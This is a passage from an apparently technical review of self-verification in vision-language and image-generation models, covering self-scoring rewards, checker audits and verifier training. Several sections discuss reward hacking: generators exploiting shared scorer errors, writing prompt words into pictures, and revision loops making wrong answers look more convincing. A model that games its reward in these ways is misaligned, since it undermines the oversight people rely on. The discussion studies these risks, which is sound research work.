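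Removing the fact check lowered the 2B model's average from 62.4 to 60.9, more than removing the blind gate (61.8) or the difficulty band (62.1) did. When the model wrote its own programs, the average was 61.4, partly because only 85% of its questions matched what the program computed.

Training the parser mattered most. With an untrained parser, the solver's final score was 58.0, below the 59.2 it had before any training. For each image, the parser writes four records, and the checker judges every claim in them. The parser then trains on the record with the highest share of confirmed claims, if that record is clearly better than the average.

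But most of this benefit didn't depend on the checker. When Heakl and colleagues trained the parser on a randomly chosen record for each image, the solver reached 61.5. Choosing the record claim by claim added 0.9 points. The checker made more difference to the labels. After claim-by-claim selection, 96.1% of answers were correct, compared with 91.0% after random selection and 86.8% with no parser training.

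Heakl and colleagues think the solver got worse with the untrained parser because 13.2% of its training answers were wrong. Yet majority voting had a higher error rate in the human check, and most of the systems that rely on it improved slightly. The source of the errors may matter as well as their number. A majority vote returns the answer the model already gives most often, so training on it may change little. A computed answer can contradict the model's most common answer, so training on it helps more when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong.

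Repeating the whole process on the same images raised the 2B model's average gain from 3.18 points after one round to 3.41 after two and 3.84 after three. Scores rose in every round on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, MMStar, the score peaked after the first round but stayed above its starting level. Three rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, and rising scores don't establish that the labels stayed as accurate as in the first round.

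### Auditing the checker

The parser and checker share the same weights, so the checker might confirm the parser's mistakes. Training could make this worse by teaching the parser to write whatever the checker accepts. Heakl and colleagues tested for this by comparing the parser's records with human annotations, using an F1 score, which falls when a record contains false facts or omits true ones. The score rose by 5.0 points for photographs, 6.6 for charts and 7.4 for diagrams, so the parser became more accurate. Diagrams remained the hardest, with a final score of 82.6.

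A second test examined the checker's verdicts. Heakl and colleagues took 1,170 claims from 150 of the parser's records and added 247 false claims, which they made by changing a number or a label. Their 2B checker and four other models judged all 1,417 claims. The last column shows each model's agreement with the VQS checker as Cohen's kappa.

| Checker | Parser's claims accepted | Planted errors accepted | Agreement with VQS checker |
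|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B (used in VQS) | 94.4% | 1.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3% | 1.6% | 0.837 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.1% | 4.0% | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.5% | 0.4% | 0.807 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 86.1% | 5.7% | 0.660 |

The VQS checker rejected 244 of the 247 planted errors, so it doesn't approve everything. It did much better than the medical verifiers, but those verifiers were judging their own wrong answers, whereas the errors here were planted by people. The planted errors also raise the agreement scores, because nearly every model rejects them.

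Heakl and colleagues conclude that an independent check needs a larger model, and that changing the model family is not enough. The two 8B models come from different families but agreed with each other more closely (0.877) than either agreed with the VQS checker. SmolVLM2, which is about the same size as the VQS checker, agreed least with all the others and accepted the most planted errors. But five models are too few to settle the question, and two large models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted only one planted error and rejected almost twice as many of the parser's own claims as the VQS checker did, so it may have caught errors the smaller model missed.

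The checkers disagreed more about some kinds of claim than others. Of the claims about diagram arrows that the VQS checker accepted, 26.7% were rejected by at least two other checkers. The figure was 8.3% for claims about chart values and zero for claims that an object was present. Heakl and colleagues treat these figures as warnings, since the other checkers can also be wrong. The disputed arrow claims are still a concern because questions about following arrows produced the second-largest gain in training. People with limited time to review labels would do best to start with the ones about arrows.

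### Testing a description without the image

In Li and colleagues' system, Vision-SR1, the model checks whether it has described an image well enough to answer a question from the description alone. The model first receives the image and question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It then answers again using only the question and its description. The description earns a reward if the second answer is correct, and the first answer earns a separate reward if it is correct.

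A description of the photograph with one mug would probably fail if it mentioned only a table and a kettle, because the model could not tell from it how many mugs there were. The method is meant to stop a model from ignoring the image and guessing from the wording of the question.

Li and colleagues compared Vision-SR1, which also rewards the model's descriptions, with training that rewarded only the final answer, using the same 47,000 examples. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 52.9 over eight benchmarks with the description reward and 50.6 without it. The 7B model averaged 58.8 with it and 57.4 without. The 3B model had already reached 50.8 after learning the answer format, before any reinforcement learning, so the description reward accounts for all of the model's improvement after that.

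Both rewards depend on known answers to the training questions, although Li and colleagues call the method self-rewarding. Without those answers, the test would measure only whether the description leads to the answer the model already prefers. A description that reports two mugs leads to "2", and a majority vote would mark that as correct. Even with known answers, a false description can earn the reward if the model guesses the answer from the question alone, or if the description gets the answer right but other details wrong.

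## Image generators that score their own pictures

A unified multimodal model can test its own pictures by checking whether the prompt can be recovered from them, much as Vision-SR1 tests a description by checking whether it leads to the right answer. One part of the model draws a picture, another part reads it, and training favours pictures from which the prompt is easiest to recover. Experiments of this kind have produced the strongest results in favour of self-checking.

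Checking may be easier here because drawing a picture and reading one are different tasks. A model drawing two cats has to settle the position, outline and fur of each animal and avoid adding a third, while a model checking the drawing only has to recognise the cats and count them. In the mug example, by contrast, the generator and the verifier both had to count the same mugs.

An image generator can also check its picture against the user's prompt, which describes what the picture should contain. A model answering a question about a photograph has no such description of the right answer. The prompt comes from outside the model, but the check still depends on the model's own interpretation of the picture.

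### Recovering the prompt from the picture

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, call their version Self-SpectraReward. The reading part never gives a verdict. It receives the finished picture and then the prompt, one token at a time, and the system records the probability it gave to each token before seeing it. The reward is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

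R(x, y) = (1 / (T − 1)) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ, y), summed over t = 1 to T − 1

Here y is the picture, x is the prompt, T is the number of tokens in the prompt, and p is the probability assigned by the reading part. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a score closer to zero is better. If the prompt is "a photo of two cats" and the picture shows five, the word "two" becomes less likely and the average falls. Huang and colleagues observed this drop in a small test with matched pairs of pictures. The probability of "guitar" also fell sharply when a chair replaced the guitar.

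Some prompts are easier to guess than others even without a picture, which might seem to distort the reward. Suppose a picture of two cats scores −1.0, a picture of five cats scores −1.3, and the same prompt would score −2.5 with no picture at all. Subtracting the text-only score gives 1.5 and 1.2, and the difference between the pictures is still 0.3. In general, if b is the text-only score and R̄ is the average reward for the group,

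(Rᵢ − b) − (R̄ − b) = Rᵢ − R̄

Like GRPO, training compares outputs for the same prompt, so it uses only these differences. How predictable the prompt is therefore doesn't affect which pictures training favours.

The same arithmetic removes part of the leniency seen in other self-checks. If the part of the model that reads pictures overrates them all by the same amount, perhaps because the model drew them, that amount also cancels, but errors that vary from picture to picture remain.

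Scores for different prompts are not comparable in this way. A perfect picture of "a zebra beside a purple harp" might score −2.0, worse than the −1.3 for five cats, because the words in the zebra prompt are hard to guess.

### BAGEL as its own scorer

Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL, an open unified multimodal model, for 380 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 pictures per prompt. The nine reward models they compared were BAGEL's own reading part and eight external vision-language models with 4 to 235 billion parameters.

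They then tested the trained generators on five benchmarks that use other prompts and scoring methods. GenEval checks objects, counts, colours and positions, and GenEval2 is a harder successor. TIIF-Bench and DPG-Bench test detailed instructions, and WISE tests prompts that require general knowledge. The table compares the original BAGEL with versions trained either on scores from Qwen3-VL-30B, the best external scorer overall, or on BAGEL's own scores. All figures are out of 100.

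| Benchmark | Original BAGEL | External scorer | Own scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 84.0 | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| GenEval2 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 33.9 |
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 75.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 78.6 | 84.8 | 84.3 |
| DPG-Bench | 85.0 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| WISE, with written reasoning first | 70 | 74 | 76 |
| WISE, without reasoning | 53 | 53 | 52 |

The generator's own scorer beat Qwen3-VL-30B by 1.2 points on GenEval, 2.1 on GenEval2 and 2 on WISE with reasoning. It was slightly behind on the other benchmarks, and without reasoning neither version improved on WISE. On GenEval, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 without instruction training did better than Qwen3-VL-30B as an external scorer, reaching 88.7, which was 0.8 points behind the generator's own scorer.

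These leads are too small to be strong evidence, since the paper gives one score per configuration and no measure of variation between training runs. Drawing at a higher resolution alone raised the original BAGEL's GenEval score from 84.0 to 86.6. It is safer to conclude that BAGEL's own reading part trained it about as well as the best external models did. That is still striking, because the developer needs no second model and the improvement over the original BAGEL is much larger than the differences between scorers.

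How the researchers obtained the reward mattered more than which model supplied it. When they asked for a rating from 1 to 5, training lowered the GenEval score from 84.0 to 77.7. When they asked whether the picture showed the prompt and used the probability of "yes", the score fell to 83.1. When they averaged the prompt's log-probabilities, it rose to 89.5. The 89.5 result used BAGEL's own scorer, so the other two rewards probably also came from BAGEL.

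The same model could become worse or better at drawing, depending on how the researchers extracted its judgment. Huang and colleagues blame poor calibration and noise in the ratings. A five-point scale also produces many ties, and if all 16 pictures get a 4, they provide no training signal. Song and colleagues had a similar problem with text models that kept awarding 10 out of 10.

The headline comparison with an earlier method, AlphaGRPO, makes the new reward look better than it is. AlphaGRPO, which breaks the prompt into separate questions and has a model check each one, scored 4.5 points lower on GenEval, but it also used a different training algorithm. With the same algorithm as Self-SpectraReward, the question-based reward reached 88.0, and the gap shrank to 1.5 points.

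### Word-by-word and regional scores

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, had already used almost the same reward on another unified model, X-Omni. They describe their method, GvU, as rewarding the model token by token, but it combines the token probabilities into one score per picture before training:

P(x | y) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Here p₁ to p_L are the probabilities of the prompt's L tokens, each given the picture and the tokens before it. This geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability, so it ranks pictures in the same order as Self-SpectraReward would with the same reader and tokens. GvU trains on 50,000 text prompts and uses no outside reward model.

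X-Omni's GenEval score rose from 68 to 81 and its DPG-Bench score from 84.1 to 85.7. On GenEval++, which has more complex prompts, its score rose from 28.2 to 40.4. On that benchmark, its score for prompts that combined positions and counts rose from 15.0 to 52.5, but its score for plain counting prompts fell from 50.0 to 40.0.

Pan and colleagues also trained a version of X-Omni that read images slightly better than the regular one but generated them much worse. With training, its GenEval score rose from 21 to about 50. This fits the idea that self-scoring works by using a model's ability to read images to improve its ability to generate them, though a weak generator also has more room to improve.

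Averaging over a whole prompt can hide an error in one small part of a picture. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the model rate regions as well as the whole image. The model first draws a set of pictures. Its reading part then scores each marked region from −1 to 1 and gives each picture's overall layout a score, which the system converts to a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, the model trains on its own pictures, and the scores determine how closely it should reproduce each region.

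If α is the layout score and r is the score of a region, the training objective gives that region a total weight of

αr + 0.5

A positive weight trains the model to reproduce the region, and a negative weight trains it to draw something else. The constant 0.5 keeps the model close to its original pictures and is meant to discourage reward hacking. It also gives most bad regions a positive weight, so the model is still trained to reproduce them. In a picture with a perfect layout score, a region rated −0.4 has a weight of 0.1. In a picture with the worst layout score, every region has a weight of 0.5.

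SRUM raised BAGEL's score on T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts with several objects and attributes, from 82.2 to 86.6. When BAGEL reasoned in writing before drawing, SRUM raised the score from 84.5 to 88.4. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 82.2 to 88.4, which compares BAGEL without SRUM or reasoning to BAGEL with both. A Qwen vision-language model judged these results. Scores on older specialised metrics also rose, but by only 1.3 to 3.3 points without reasoning.

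The self-assigned scores account for only about half of SRUM's gain on T2I-ReasonBench, a benchmark whose prompts require inference. BAGEL went from 43.8 to 45.4 when it trained on its own pictures without any scores, and to 46.8 with them.

SRUM also gets some help from a separate segmentation model, SAM, which proposes regions of the image. BAGEL then identifies and rates what is in them. SAM can't assess whether a region matches the prompt. BLIP3o, another unified model, found its own regions and improved by only 1.1 points on T2I-CompBench.

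### Why a matched scorer might train better

Huang and colleagues suggest that BAGEL's reading part does well because it matches the generator. The two parts share a tokenizer, an image encoder and much of their training data, so the reading part should be good at ranking the kinds of pictures the generator produces, even if it is no better at understanding images in general.

SRUM offers some support for self-scoring. On saved pictures, BAGEL's scores correlated with the final judge's at 0.58, compared with 0.43 for external scorers. BAGEL also did slightly better when trained on its own scores than on those of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (88.4 against 88.0). The final judge was also a Qwen model, so any bias towards its own model family would have worked against this result.

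Another result in *Read It Back* suggests, more specifically, that BAGEL's small advantage may come from receiving more of the image's data than external scorers do. BAGEL draws using a compressed encoding of the image, and its reading part can receive this encoding alongside the usual visual features, while external scorers never do. Without the encoding, BAGEL's GenEval result as its own scorer fell from 89.5 to 87.8, and it also trailed Qwen3-VL-30B on both kinds of TIIF-Bench prompts. Access to the encoding is one kind of match between generator and scorer, but it is little evidence about shared training.

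Scorers may also differ in how well they caption images. BAGEL did worse when trained with Qwen3-VL-235B as the scorer than with the 30-billion-parameter version, and Gemma was a better scorer before instruction training than after it. Huang and colleagues suspect that later training emphasises skills the reward doesn't need. If so, BAGEL's reading part could be a good scorer because it captions well, whichever model made the picture.

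The paper repeats the comparison with a second unified model, OmniGen2. Training with scores from OmniGen2's own reader, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, raised its average over four tests from 79.7 to 84.9, compared with 83.7 for the external 30-billion-parameter scorer. Most of the 1.2-point difference came from long TIIF-Bench prompts. Swapping the readers, so that BAGEL's scores OmniGen2's pictures and vice versa, would better test whether the match between reader and generator explains the difference. If it does, each generator should improve most when scored by its own reader. The paper doesn't report this test.

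Even if the explanation is right, a matched scorer can miss errors it shares with the generator. Jin, Niu and colleagues describe a prompt that assigns 1 to an apple, 2 to a banana and 3 to a watermelon, then asks for the fruit that corresponds to 1 + 3 − 2 + 1. The answer is a watermelon, but the model reasons incorrectly and draws an apple. A scorer that made the same arithmetic mistake would score the apple as correct.

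A shared error can also make the generator worse. Suppose the reading part tends to count two overlapping mugs as one. For the prompt "five mugs", it may then score a picture of six mugs, two of them overlapping, higher than a correct picture. Training would teach the generator to draw the sixth mug, and the reward would rise as the pictures got worse.

### Looking for reward hacking

Improvement on outside benchmarks is good evidence that this has not happened on a large scale. GenEval, for instance, uses automatic object detectors that are separate from BAGEL's reading part. Huang and colleagues also tested narrower optimisation by training another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, directly on GenEval's scoring rule. It reached 92.8 on GenEval but only 75.3 on long TIIF-Bench prompts. With prompt recovery as the reward and an external scorer, it reached 85.7 on GenEval and 84.6 on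 the long TIIF-Bench prompts.

Neither that comparison nor the main results include human ratings or a deliberate search for pictures that exploit the reward. The training run was also short, and Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training did well for hundreds of steps before it collapsed, although steps in the two experiments are not equivalent. GvU is more reassuring about longer training, since its scores on three benchmarks were still well above their starting points after 12,000 steps.

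A generator could exploit this reward by writing the prompt's words in the picture, which would make the prompt very predictable. BAGEL's largest gain on short TIIF-Bench prompts was on those that ask for visible text, where its score rose from 33 to 61. That gain is legitimate because those prompts call for lettering, but the same reward might also encourage captions that nobody requested. Counting unrequested words in pictures made before and after training would be an easy way to find out whether it does.

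The reward also captures little that the prompt leaves out. Huang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", which implies steam without mentioning it. A picture of "a woman waving" could score well even if her hand has six fingers. They add that the reward doesn't directly target safety or aesthetics, and that the loop pulls the generator toward the model's own understanding, which may differ from what people want. For models trained this way, they recommend safety filters, audits for bias and human evaluation.

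### When the scorer changes too

SRUM freezes the reading part while it scores, so the scoring standard stays fixed while the generator learns. Training both parts could improve the standard, but they could also learn matching errors. For example, the generator might draw three cats for "two cats" while the reading part learns to call three cats "two", so the parts would agree perfectly even though both were wrong.

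Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Solve, Generate*, train both abilities using unlabelled images. One role writes questions about an image, and a second, the solver, answers each question under several wordings. Training rewards the solver for matching its own most common answer. To score a new picture, the system has the solver describe a real image, has the generator draw from that description, and asks the solver the same questions about both images. The main part of the reward is

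S = (1 / M) Σⱼ m(âⱼ, aⱼ)

where M is the number of questions, aⱼ is the solver's answer for the real image, âⱼ is its answer for the generated one, and m measures how well they match. The system also has the solver caption the new picture and compares the result with the original description. It uses frozen similarity models for this, so the reward has a small outside component.

BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 82 to 85, and its score on the college-level questions of MMMU rose by 3.5 points, so image understanding and image generation can evidently improve together. But S measures agreement between two answers from the same solver. If the solver counts four mugs in a photograph of five, a generated picture in which it also counts four gets the highest score. The solver's gains on MMMU make such errors less likely on average but don't show which pictures still contain them.

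Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026) report a less favourable result in *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*. They re-implemented two earlier joint-training methods on Janus-Pro-1B, a small unified model. SUDER rewards each part of the model according to how well the other can recover its input, much like Self-SpectraReward applied in both directions. In UniRL, the model answers questions about its own pictures, and the correct answers follow from the prompt. The table compares both with the new method, MATE. The understanding score averages nine benchmarks, and the last column measures how similar an image is to the original after being described and redrawn eight times.

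| Model | GenEval | Understanding | Similarity after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 74.4 | 56.9 | 0.779 |
| With SUDER | 74.3 | 56.3 | 0.745 |
| With UniRL | 75.2 | 55.7 | 0.758 |
| With MATE | 76.8 | 57.6 | 0.824 |

SUDER and UniRL both made the model slightly worse at understanding images, and neither helped it preserve an image over repeated rounds. MATE improved all three measures, but it takes its scores from UnifiedReward, a frozen outside model. In MATE, one part of the model proposes several descriptions or pictures, UnifiedReward filters out those that don't match the source, and the other part trains on the remaining one it handles worst. Without the filter, a wrong description can look like a difficult one. Removing it lowered both the generation and understanding averages.

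There is only thin evidence that a changing scorer needs a fixed outside reference. Each result comes from one run of a small model, and MATE's developers re-implemented the competing methods themselves. Zhou and colleagues also state that all the methods used the same scoring functions, so it is unclear how far the SUDER run relied on the model's own scores. MATE's reward also includes image similarity, which gave it an advantage in the last column.

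### What the score says about one picture

Higher benchmark scores mean the trained generator draws correct pictures more often. They don't show whether a person can trust the score the generator gives a particular picture, and none of these papers reports a false acceptance rate for those scores.

After training on its own scores, BAGEL still failed about one in ten GenEval prompts and about one in six of those that involved counting. Its reward only ranks pictures for the same prompt, so it doesn't identify these failures. If all 16 pictures show the wrong number of cats, one still comes first and training still favours it.

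The raw numbers are also hard to interpret. GvU's reward started at about 0.045 for the regular version of X-Omni, which drew 68% of GenEval's pictures correctly. The reward is an average probability per token of the prompt, so 0.045 doesn't mean a picture has a 4.5% chance of being right. Pan and colleagues tested the reward's sensitivity by deleting words for number, colour and position from the prompts, and the reward fell. But deleting words also changes how predictable the remaining text is, and that effect cancels only when the prompt stays the same. Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test with the cats by changing the picture instead, but it was very small.

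Using the score to accept or reject pictures would require adjusting it for how predictable the prompt is, setting a threshold for acceptance, and measuring error rates on pictures that people have labelled. Those pictures should come from the generator after it has been trained against the score. That training removes mistakes the scorer detects, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones it misses. A scorer that catches most of the original BAGEL's errors could therefore catch a much smaller share of the errors in the model it helped to train.

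## Training a model to be a better checker

Most of the verifiers described so far had little or no training in checking, so better training might make them less lenient. This training requires examples known to contain errors. Researchers can plant mistakes in correct examples, compare the model's answers with known correct ones, or have a stronger model find the faults. All three approaches use information from outside the model, and a checker is likely to improve most on the kinds of error that this information covers.

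### How far models trailed people

*Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViVerBench to measure how well models check images before this training. Each of its 3,594 items pairs an image with a claim, and the model has to say whether the claim is true. The 16 tasks range from objects and counts to charts, screenshots and mazes. Half of the claims are true, so guessing or approving every claim scores 50%.

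Human experts scored 93.2%, while the best of the nine leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 74.5% and 74.4%. On mazes, where people were almost perfect, no model exceeded 59% and GPT-5 scored 51%. Models did better than the experts on one task, which involved LaTeX notation for formulas. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 92% on it and the experts scored 71%.

The overall human lead may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the experts' wrong answers to find and remove faulty items. The model scores are also from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models that may do considerably better.

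A model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a photograph shows five mugs and the claim is that there are six. A model that sees only four will correctly reject the claim, but it would also reject the true claim of five. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the models by counting the rejection of a false claim only if the model's explanation matched the known error. They used GPT-4.1 to compare the two. Under this scoring, GPT-5's overall score fell to 68.7%, and its maze score fell from 51% to 32%.

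### Learning from planted errors

Zhang and colleagues then trained a checker, OmniVerifier-7B, on errors that they had planted themselves. They used two methods.

- GPT-5 described only what was clearly visible in a complex image, which gave a true claim. It then changed a detail, such as an object's colour or position, to make a false one.
- The description stayed the same, but an image editor painted over one of the objects it mentioned.

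In both cases, the researchers knew what was wrong because they had caused it. They had another model, Seed 1.5-VL, judge each example ten times and kept only those it got right at least six times. This removed faulty examples, but it probably also removed examples with subtle errors that Seed 1.5-VL tends to miss.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on a final set of 28,000 examples. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on whether the true-or-false verdict was correct. The table shows the results on ViVerBench, first scored on the verdict alone and then with explanations also required to match.

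| Task | Verdict, before | Verdict, after | With explanation, before | With explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 tasks | 57.0% | 65.3% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Objects | 53.1% | 72.8% | 52.6% | 68.8% |
| Spatial relations | 50.4% | 74.2% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Counting | 46.7% | 56.6% | 44.0% | 46.2% |
| Charts | 55.6% | 54.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| Robotics | 67.1% | 72.8% | 62.7% | 42.4% |

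The headline gain of 8.3 points shrinks to 3.6 when the explanation must also be correct. On objects and spatial relations, which resemble the planted errors, the improvement is large by either measure. On robotics, OmniVerifier-7B gave more correct verdicts than the original model but far fewer correct explanations. It probably learned to reject more claims in general, including some it could not assess. Anyone using its explanations to fix a problem would often look in the wrong place.

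Zhang and colleagues also trained checkers on a single task each. Training on objects alone improved results on attributes, charts and spatial relations, but had little effect on mazes. Training on mazes alone helped with almost nothing else. They recommend separate training data for tasks that, like mazes, require extended reasoning.

### Grading the explanation too

A reward based only on the verdict encourages such unfounded rejections, since a guess is right half the time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, therefore also reward the checker for identifying the error. They compared two forms of explanation. In one, the checker describes the error in words, and a separate language model decides whether the description matches the known one. In the other, the checker draws a box around the faulty part of the image, and a simple rule compares it with the correct box:

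overlap = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

If the boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by half its width, the overlap score, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is one-third. Drawing a box around the whole image scores low because it greatly increases the total area.

Training with boxes and training with written explanations worked about equally well, although the paper claims that boxes "beat" explanations. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.4% on ViVerBench before training, 67.1% after training with boxes and 67.0% after training with written explanations. Boxes were faster to grade, since the fixed rule that scored them took a fraction of a millisecond per answer and the language model that scored explanations took 20 milliseconds. The paper also argues that a fixed rule prevents the checker from exploiting weaknesses in a model that grades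 it. That is plausible, but the nearly equal scores give no sign that such exploitation harmed the checkers trained with written explanations.

How the researchers combined the two rewards mattered slightly more. In the joint version, the system scores a false claim by multiplying the explanation score by the verdict score, so a checker that wrongly accepts the claim gets no credit for locating the error. In the separate version, each false claim appears twice in the training data, once with a reward only for the verdict and once with a reward only for the box. The checker can therefore learn where errors are before its verdicts are reliable.

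The separate version raised Qwen3-VL-8B to 68.0%, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting checker OmniVerifier-M1. Its counting score rose from 48.9% to 56.5%, but its maze score fell from 42.0% to 38.0%. The same further training raised OmniVerifier-7B's counting score from 52.7% to 71.0% but lowered its robotics score from 72.8% to 58.9%. Boxes seem to help with errors that have a clear location, such as a missing mug, but to somewhat hurt performance on tasks where the error lies in a sequence of moves.

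These results leave the value of grading explanations uncertain. The reported scores do not include a Qwen3-VL-8B trained on verdicts alone, so some of the 2.6-point gain may come from practice at checking. On ViVerBench, the scores also measure only verdicts, although the new reward was meant to improve explanations. Better results on RefCOCO, a test of locating a described object, suggest that the checker did learn to point more accurately.

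### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally. Researchers working with text have trained checkers on natural mistakes, which they identified using known answers. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studies a loop in which Qwen3-8B solves a difficult problem, checks the solution, and revises it using its own feedback.

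Without training, the verifier gave solutions higher scores from round to round, while their accuracy barely changed. The generator revises until the verifier flags no more problems, so the loop favours solutions the verifier accepts. If a proof relies on a false step and the verifier flags only a lack of detail, the generator can add detail and keep the false step, which makes the solution look more convincing though it is still wrong.

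A known final answer reveals that a solution is wrong without revealing where. Wu and Raghunathan therefore use complete reference solutions. A model that cannot find the flaw unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. Their method, self-trained verification, uses the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. Training minimises

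loss = D(V(x, y), V*(x, y, s)) + λ × verdict loss

Here x is the problem, y the attempt and s the reference solution. V is the student's probability distribution over possible feedback, V* is the teacher's, and D measures how much the two differ. The second term penalises wrong verdicts, with weight λ. After training, the student checks attempts without reference solutions.

During training, the student writes its own feedback and learns how the teacher's probabilities differ from its own at each point. Training the student to copy the teacher's finished feedback did not help, and training it on verdicts alone helped only slightly.

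Wu and Raghunathan tested the loop on two sets of about 150 mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B had solved the "Hard" problems in fewer than 20% of attempts and had never solved the "Hardest" ones. After up to 20 rounds, accuracy on the Hard set was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the Hardest set, accuracy roughly doubled, to 5.5%. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct, which is stronger evidence for oversight than the gain in accuracy.

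The researchers next trained the generator inside the loop, with the verifier fixed. The reward depended on whether the final solution matched the known answer. They started from a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. Its accuracy on the first try, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest set.

Another comparison suggests that the better verifier accounts for only a small part of this gain. The table shows average accuracy over the two problem sets.

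| Generator training | First try | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own untrained feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

About four-fifths of the first-try gain remained when the generator used its own untrained feedback. Most of the gain seems to come from practice at revising, with rewards based on known answers. The trained verifier made a larger difference over repeated rounds.

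### Does learning to answer teach checking?

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it a good checker. If it did, developers wouldn't need to train models separately for checking. The researchers used three Qwen2.5 models on text mathematics, training one version of each only to answer and another only to judge its own answers. A program labelled those answers right or wrong by comparing them with known ones, and the training batches contained equal numbers of each.

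The first three columns of results show how accurately the models judged solutions written by another model. The last two show the models' own average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Checking, original | Checking, trained to answer | Checking, trained to check | Answering, trained to answer | Answering, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
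| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained to check answered about as well as models trained to answer, and the 7B version needed only about a quarter as much text. In this test, training to answer didn't improve checking in the two smaller models, but it improved the 7B model's checking almost as much as training to check did. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning to answer doesn't improve checking therefore fits only the smaller models.

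Training also made self-checks more useful for choosing among answers. Chen and colleagues combined a majority vote with the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers. Before training, the verdicts added almost nothing to accuracy on three tests and reduced it by 3.6 points on the fourth. After training, they raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three tests and did not change it on the other.

Chen and colleagues discard every problem that the model gets wrong in all of its attempts, reasoning that such problems teach it little. This matters for oversight because it leaves out the consistent errors that neither a vote nor a fresh attempt exposes. They leave open whether their findings extend to multimodal reasoning.

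### Self-checking in vision-language models

Two projects have trained vision-language models to check their own answers, both with outside help. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) first has GPT-4o solve visual problems with known answers. When GPT-4o makes a mistake, it reviews and corrects its reasoning until it reaches the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learns to imitate these records of solving, checking and correcting. It then writes several attempts of its own, and a stronger vision-language model ranks them by correctness and quality of checking.

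In one example from Qian and colleagues, the trained model first gives an angle sum as 720°, then checks its work and corrects it to 1,080°. They report higher accuracy on mathematics benchmarks and on diagram questions outside the training tasks. The information about errors comes from the known answers and the two stronger models.

*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) relies on known answers and does not use a stronger model as judge. It first shows how much the wording of a check can affect accuracy. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changing only the verification prompt moved final accuracy on VQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 47.2% to 52.4%. The effect was much smaller on science questions, and the best prompt for photographs was not the best for tables.

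Asking the model to write its own checking questions didn't solve the problem. On VQA, accuracy fell from 51.7% with one such question to 50.2% with three. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's original uncertainty carries over into the questions. In the medical experiments, MirageCheck did better with questions the model had written, but each question targeted the difference between two specific answers.

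Zhu and colleagues' method, MOTIVE, uses five fixed prompts. For each one, the system records the probability the model gives to "yes, this answer is correct", then averages the five. If the average is high enough, it returns the answer. Otherwise, the model tries again. They justify averaging with a bound on the expected squared error:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

K is the number of prompts, σ² is the maximum variance of one prompt's error, and ρ is the maximum correlation between the errors of two prompts. Using five prompts reduces the bound by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 16% if the correlation is 0.8.

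The bound also assumes that each prompt is unbiased, so that its errors average out to zero. A lenient model violates this assumption, because all five prompts can overestimate the chance that its answer is right. MOTIVE addresses this with training that compares each prompt's probability, and the average of all five, with whether the answer was correct. The abstract reports that MOTIVE outperformed other self-checking and self-correction methods on five benchmarks with three small models.

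Higher final accuracy is only indirect evidence that a model has become better at checking. Chen and colleagues found that training a model to check answers can improve the answers it gives even when it doesn't check them.

### One model that plants, finds and repairs errors

*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) aims to reduce the need for stronger models and labelled errors. Its system, PROVE, starts from 48,000 images with captions assumed to be correct. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, plays three roles. The Mutator changes one detail of a caption, for example from "five mugs" to "four mugs". The Verifier judges the altered caption and explains any error. The Repairer uses the explanation to correct the caption, which the Verifier then judges again.

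The two rewards are

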